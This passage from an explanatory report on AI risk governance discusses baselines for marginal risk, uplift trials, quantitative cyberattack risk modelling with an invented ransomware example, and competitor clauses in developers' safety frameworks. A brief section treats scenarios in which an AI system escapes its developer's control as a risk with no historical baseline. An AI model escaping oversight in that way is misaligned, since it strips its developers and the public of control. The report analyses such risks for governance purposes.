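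Other reporting schemes are more flexible. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), the OECD's framework distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors and has categories for human error, misuse and overreliance on AI. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a field that could hold several causes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an aviation system that goes further. It classifies accidents at four levels, and a sales target would fit under the level that covers organisational influences.

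An AI incident database could adopt that idea by recording what the organisation was trying to maximise and whether people or fixed rules would have caused the same harm. Editors would often have to leave both fields blank. They work from public reports, which seldom include a company's targets, and Atherton and McGregor tell them not to speculate about motives in their descriptions. To judge what would have happened without the AI, they would also need records of similar harm that did not involve AI, which the database excludes by design.

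## Against which baseline should AI's added risk be measured?

To measure the risk that an AI system adds, analysts compare the situation with the system to a baseline, such as the world without it. The difference is the marginal risk:

marginal risk = risk with the AI system − risk in the baseline.

The same system can look dangerous against one baseline and harmless against another, so a figure for marginal risk means little without its baseline.

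Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, applied the idea to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many people feared that these would help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues wanted to know how much the open models added to the risk from older technology. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their method. For emails that trick people into giving up passwords, an analyst would:

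1. Specify the threat, including who would send the emails and to whom.
2. Estimate the risk without open models, since fraudsters already write such emails.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add, for instance whether more emails get past the filters or fool their readers.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against this addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

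Kapoor and colleagues found that researchers had often covered different steps, which explains some of their disagreements. One study might show that a model writes convincing emails and another that filters stop most of them, and both could be right. They also concluded that the research at the time was not enough to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. That doesn't show the marginal risk was small, and the models of early 2024 are a poor guide to current ones.

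### Four baselines

Four baselines are common, and each suits a different purpose.

| Baseline | What the comparison reveals | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Everything that AI has added so far | The world without AI becomes harder to reconstruct each year |
| Existing AI | What one more model changes | It treats the risk from earlier models as normal |
| A search engine | Whether the model does more than find public information | Access to information may not be what holds people back |
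| A human expert | Whether the model can replace a scarce skill | Most people can't get an expert's help |

In persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved opinions by about 13 percentage points, but what this adds to a political campaign depends on what the campaign would have done without AI.

| Alternative to the AI | Effect of the alternative (points) | Added by AI (points) |
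|---|---|---|
| No conversation about the issue | 0 | 13 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | About 6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | About 3 |
| An equally persuasive AI model | 13 | 0 |

Without misreporting anything, someone could cite the last row to show that the AI was harmless or the first to show that it was dangerous. A campaign that can't afford canvassers gains the full 13 points for each voter it gets into conversation, so the AI shouldn't be dismissed just because elite debaters come close to matching it. A campaign already using a similar model gains almost nothing from a new one.

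When an AI system takes over an existing job, the natural baseline is whatever did the job before. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) recommends this comparison when nobody can check the answers, perhaps because the outcome is years away or checking would cost too much. Even then, it may be possible to tell whether the new system does worse than the old one.

The weakness of this approach is that the old system may never have been safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that many existing systems were never formally certified, so showing that an AI system is no worse than the baseline supports a safety claim less strongly than proving that it meets its specification. If Australia had replaced Robodebt's income averaging with an AI system that sent the same false demands to the same people, the marginal risk would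 have been zero.

### Testing people with and without AI

An uplift trial measures how much an AI system improves what people can do. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups and set both the same task, but give only one group the AI. The random division makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in ability. The tools available to the group without the AI determine the baseline.

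Without that second group, the results can be almost impossible to interpret. Stanford HAI, a research institute, calls an MIT study of open models a cautionary tale because it didn't compare them with closed models or existing technology such as web search. If participants find dangerous information with a model's help, we need to know whether they could have found it just as easily without the model.

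In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial that did make this comparison. They assigned 153 novices to work on biology tasks either with language models or with the internet only. In the language-model group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped novices complete the sequence, but so few people succeeded that the result is very uncertain. Only 4 of 77 people in the language-model group and 5 of 76 in the internet group completed it. One more success in the language-model group would have made the two rates almost identical. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 points in favour of the models, so the trial can't rule out that the models nearly doubled the success rate.

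The trial could also easily have missed a large effect. If the models had truly doubled the completion rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%, a trial of this size would have had only about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result. Completion is also a demanding measure, because someone who fails only at the last task counts the same as someone who fails at the first. The models could have helped with individual tasks without changing how many people finished.

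Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, so their trial doesn't measure how much today's models help. Uplift trials generally have this problem, because developers usually release better models before researchers can recruit people, run the tasks and publish the results. The result also applies only to novices. A trained biologist might gain more, because they could recognise the model's mistakes, or less, because they already know the information it would provide.

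### Estimating the risk step by step

Researchers can't run a trial in which people carry out real attacks on hospitals or power stations. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, instead divide an attack into parts, estimate each part without AI and then estimate it again with AI. The method has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios by combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
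2. Break each scenario into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate these quantities for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose evidence of what an AI system can do, usually its scores on standard tests (benchmarks).
5. Have experts estimate how a system with those abilities would change each quantity.
6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk.

For an attack on computers, the expected damage in a year is

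number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

Suppose that criminals use ransomware against medium-sized companies. The figures below are invented, but the calculation follows this method.

| Quantity | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 50 | 60 | 1.2-fold |
| Attempts per attacker each year | 20 | 30 | 1.5-fold |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 6% | 1.2-fold |
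| Damage per success | $400,000 | $500,000 | 1.25-fold |
| Expected damage each year | $20 million | $54 million | 2.7-fold |

The expected damage nearly triples because the increases multiply, even though no single quantity rises by more than 50%. A study that measured only the success rate would have found an increase from 5% to 6% and missed most of the added damage.

The chance of success also usually depends on several steps. Suppose that attackers have a 20% chance of getting into the company's network, then a 50% chance of running their program there, then a 50% chance of locking enough files to force a payment. Their overall chance of success is 5%. An AI that only writes better deceptive emails might raise the first figure to 24% and the total to 6%. A defence that halved the chance of getting in would halve the expected damage, whether or not the attackers used AI.

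Murray and colleagues estimate the risk without AI from incident reports, case studies and how often similar events have happened, then have a specialist review the results. To test this review, they secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities, and the reasons given for them, before sending all twelve to one reviewer. He objected to all three false ones. This is encouraging, but it shows only that one expert noticed planted errors.

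Recent historical rates also include attacks by people who already use AI, so using them as an AI-free baseline would understate what AI adds. Older rates don't have this problem, but they come from a time when companies had different software and defences.

The estimates with AI depend much more on judgement. Murray and colleagues show experts a benchmark task and ask them to suppose it is the hardest one a model can reliably solve. The experts then estimate, for example, how likely a criminal group with that model would be to develop a particular piece of malware. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They discuss their answers and estimate again. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty links a model's benchmark score to each quantity in the scenario.

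A computer then draws a value for each quantity from the experts' ranges, multiplies the values and repeats this many times (a Monte Carlo simulation). This gives a range of possible damage instead of a single figure. In the ransomware example, if each of the four increases could be 20% smaller or larger than estimated, the overall increase could be anywhere from 1.1-fold to 5.6-fold. These extremes are unlikely if the errors are independent, since some will cancel out. But an expert who overestimates how much AI helps with one step may well overestimate how much it helps with the others.

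*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In seven of them, the best AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the baseline. The increase didn't come mainly from any one of the four quantities, and AI didn't consistently help unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. For a model that could reliably solve every task in the benchmarks, the estimated risk was significantly higher still.

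These results draw on limited human expertise. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in the structured discussion, but it covered only one of the nine scenarios. To produce more estimates, the researchers used language models to simulate experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The models' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of the increases in the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage were often much smaller. Human experts might have found more uplift if they had estimated all nine scenarios, though their estimates wouldn't necessarily have been more accurate.

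The human experts disagreed most about those same quantities, which, unlike probabilities, have no upper limit. Their disagreement grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers for now. They publish the numbers so that experts can see precisely where they disagree, which is harder when everyone just calls a risk "significant".

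The finding that AI increased the risk in most scenarios is evidence against the strong claim, but it partly reflects the existing assumptions of experts and language models. It would be more convincing if the predicted increases later appeared in real losses, though a 20% increase in damage, unlike a tenfold one, could easily be lost among the other changes in a year's cybercrime.

### Risks with no earlier rate

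Past cyberattacks at least give researchers a way to estimate the risk without AI. Murray and colleagues say that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system have no such baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), an industry body's report, also calls the risks from autonomous AI behaviour "entirely novel", in contrast to those from cyberattacks and from chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

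An AI system can't escape its developer's control in a world without AI, so the baseline for this hazard is zero and AI accounts for all of the risk. Even the weak claim is therefore false here. AI's share of the risk doesn't determine how large the risk is, since a one-in-a-million chance would also be entirely due to AI. Nor can the risk be expressed as a percentage increase, because that would mean dividing by zero.

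Describing the harm more broadly makes a baseline available again. "An organisation pursues a harmful goal and outsiders can't stop it" describes some companies as well as some imagined AI systems, so one could compare the two, but the comparison would leave out what is new about the AI.

The claim that AI adds no risk may be roughly right for some hazards, but it isn't true of all of them. For those with no AI-free version, the argument is about how likely and severe they are, and historical rates are little help in estimating either.

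### When the baseline moves

Comparing each new AI model with the one before it can conceal a large increase in risk. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the existing risk by no more than 15%. Eight releases follow, and each adds 10% to the risk left by the last. Starting from 100 units, the risk grows as follows:

| After release | Risk | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
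|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 121 | 10% | 21% |
| 4 | 146 | 10% | 46% |
| 8 | 214 | 10% | 114% |

If each of eight releases is 10% riskier than the one before, every release passes when compared with its predecessor, but the total risk more than doubles (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14). Compared with the starting point, the second release would already have failed.

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) distinguish a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the most dangerous models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that companies were inconsistent in specifying which baseline they meant. They recommend that companies state their baseline, be more open about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

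A fixed baseline has disadvantages too. In the example, the eighth developer's release would count as a 114% increase in risk. Yet preventing that release would only keep the risk at 195 instead of 214, because the other seven models would still be available. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, similarly argues that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker safeguards. It also acknowledges that a moving baseline can lead to "risk creep".

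A company could use the increase in risk since the start to judge whether the total has become too large, and the increase over the previous release to see what stopping the latest model would achieve. It could report both, but it would still need a limit on the total. American aviation regulators set such a limit by requiring that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, however unsafe other aircraft may be.

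AI developers have been much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn mostly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Without a stated limit, it is hard to notice when a company starts accepting more risk.

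### Clauses about competitors

Some companies go further and use their competitors' models as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with safety frameworks referred to such comparisons. The table summarises the versions in force in October 2025.

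| Company | Comparison in its framework |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | Could adjust its safeguards if another developer released a comparably dangerous model without similar ones |
| Google DeepMind | Could change its security level for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
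| Meta | Treated a model as critical only if the threat would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | Considered what a model added to existing tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considered what a model added to public research and existing tools, such as internet search |

Anthropic and OpenAI attached conditions. Anthropic said it would acknowledge the overall risk, including its own share, and press the American government to act. OpenAI said it would adjust its safeguards only after rigorously confirming the situation, and only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also announce any change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

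That last condition is hard to verify. A company would have to know how capable its competitor's model was and what safeguards protected it, some of which the competitor might keep secret. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues note that companies struggle to assess even their own models. Companies also have a commercial reason to conclude that a rival is more reckless than it is, because safeguards take time and money.

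Even with perfect information, weaker safeguards would often add risk. An attacker might not know about the competitor's unprotected model, might find it difficult to use, or might combine it with the newly weakened model to do something that neither could do alone. Accidents also increase with the number of people using models that lack a safeguard. Suppose that a chatbot without a certain safeguard gives one user in 100,000 dangerous medical advice. A competitor with 10 million users harms about 100 of them. If a company with 20 million different users removes the same safeguard, it harms about 200 more people.

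Meta's test has a different problem when two companies release equally capable models and either would be enough for an attack. The attack could still happen if only one model were withheld, so neither counts as critical, even though withholding both would prevent it. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues compare this to a worker who develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough. Each mine's owner could say that its own precautions would not have prevented the disease, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every owner liable.

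### What a decision can change

The argument for measuring marginal risk is that it directs effort to what a decision can change. A company controls its own models but not its competitors', so an expensive safeguard that leaves the world no safer wastes money that could have prevented harm elsewhere. By the same reasoning, it would be pointless to remove a fact from a chatbot if it appears on the first page of a web search.

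The LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* rejects this defence when the harm is catastrophic. Its example is a laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Discovering that another laboratory is just as careless would not make the staff's own conduct acceptable.

In a discussion of the post, one participant considers three developers who each carry an independent risk of 80%. If that is the risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them does so is

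1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%.

If three developers each carried an independent 80% risk of causing a harm, the total risk would be 99.2%. Without one of them, it would be 96%, so each could truthfully say that it adds only 3.2 percentage points, about a thirtieth of the total. If each carried a 1% risk instead, the total would be about 3% and each would add about one point, a third of the total. A company's own contribution looks smaller when its competitors are riskier, so a test based on competitors is most lenient when the overall situation is most dangerous.

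This calculation doesn't refute the defence, because a developer that withdraws would lower the risk by only 3.2 points. But that figure holds only if the other developers don't respond. If they have clauses like those above, a company that weakens its safeguards gives them a reason to weaken theirs, and their response is part of the effect of its decision.

The result also depends on who is deciding. A single company has to take its competitors' models as given, but a government that can regulate all three developers can change the whole 99.2% risk. Existing AI is therefore the wrong baseline for the government, even where a company could reasonably use it.
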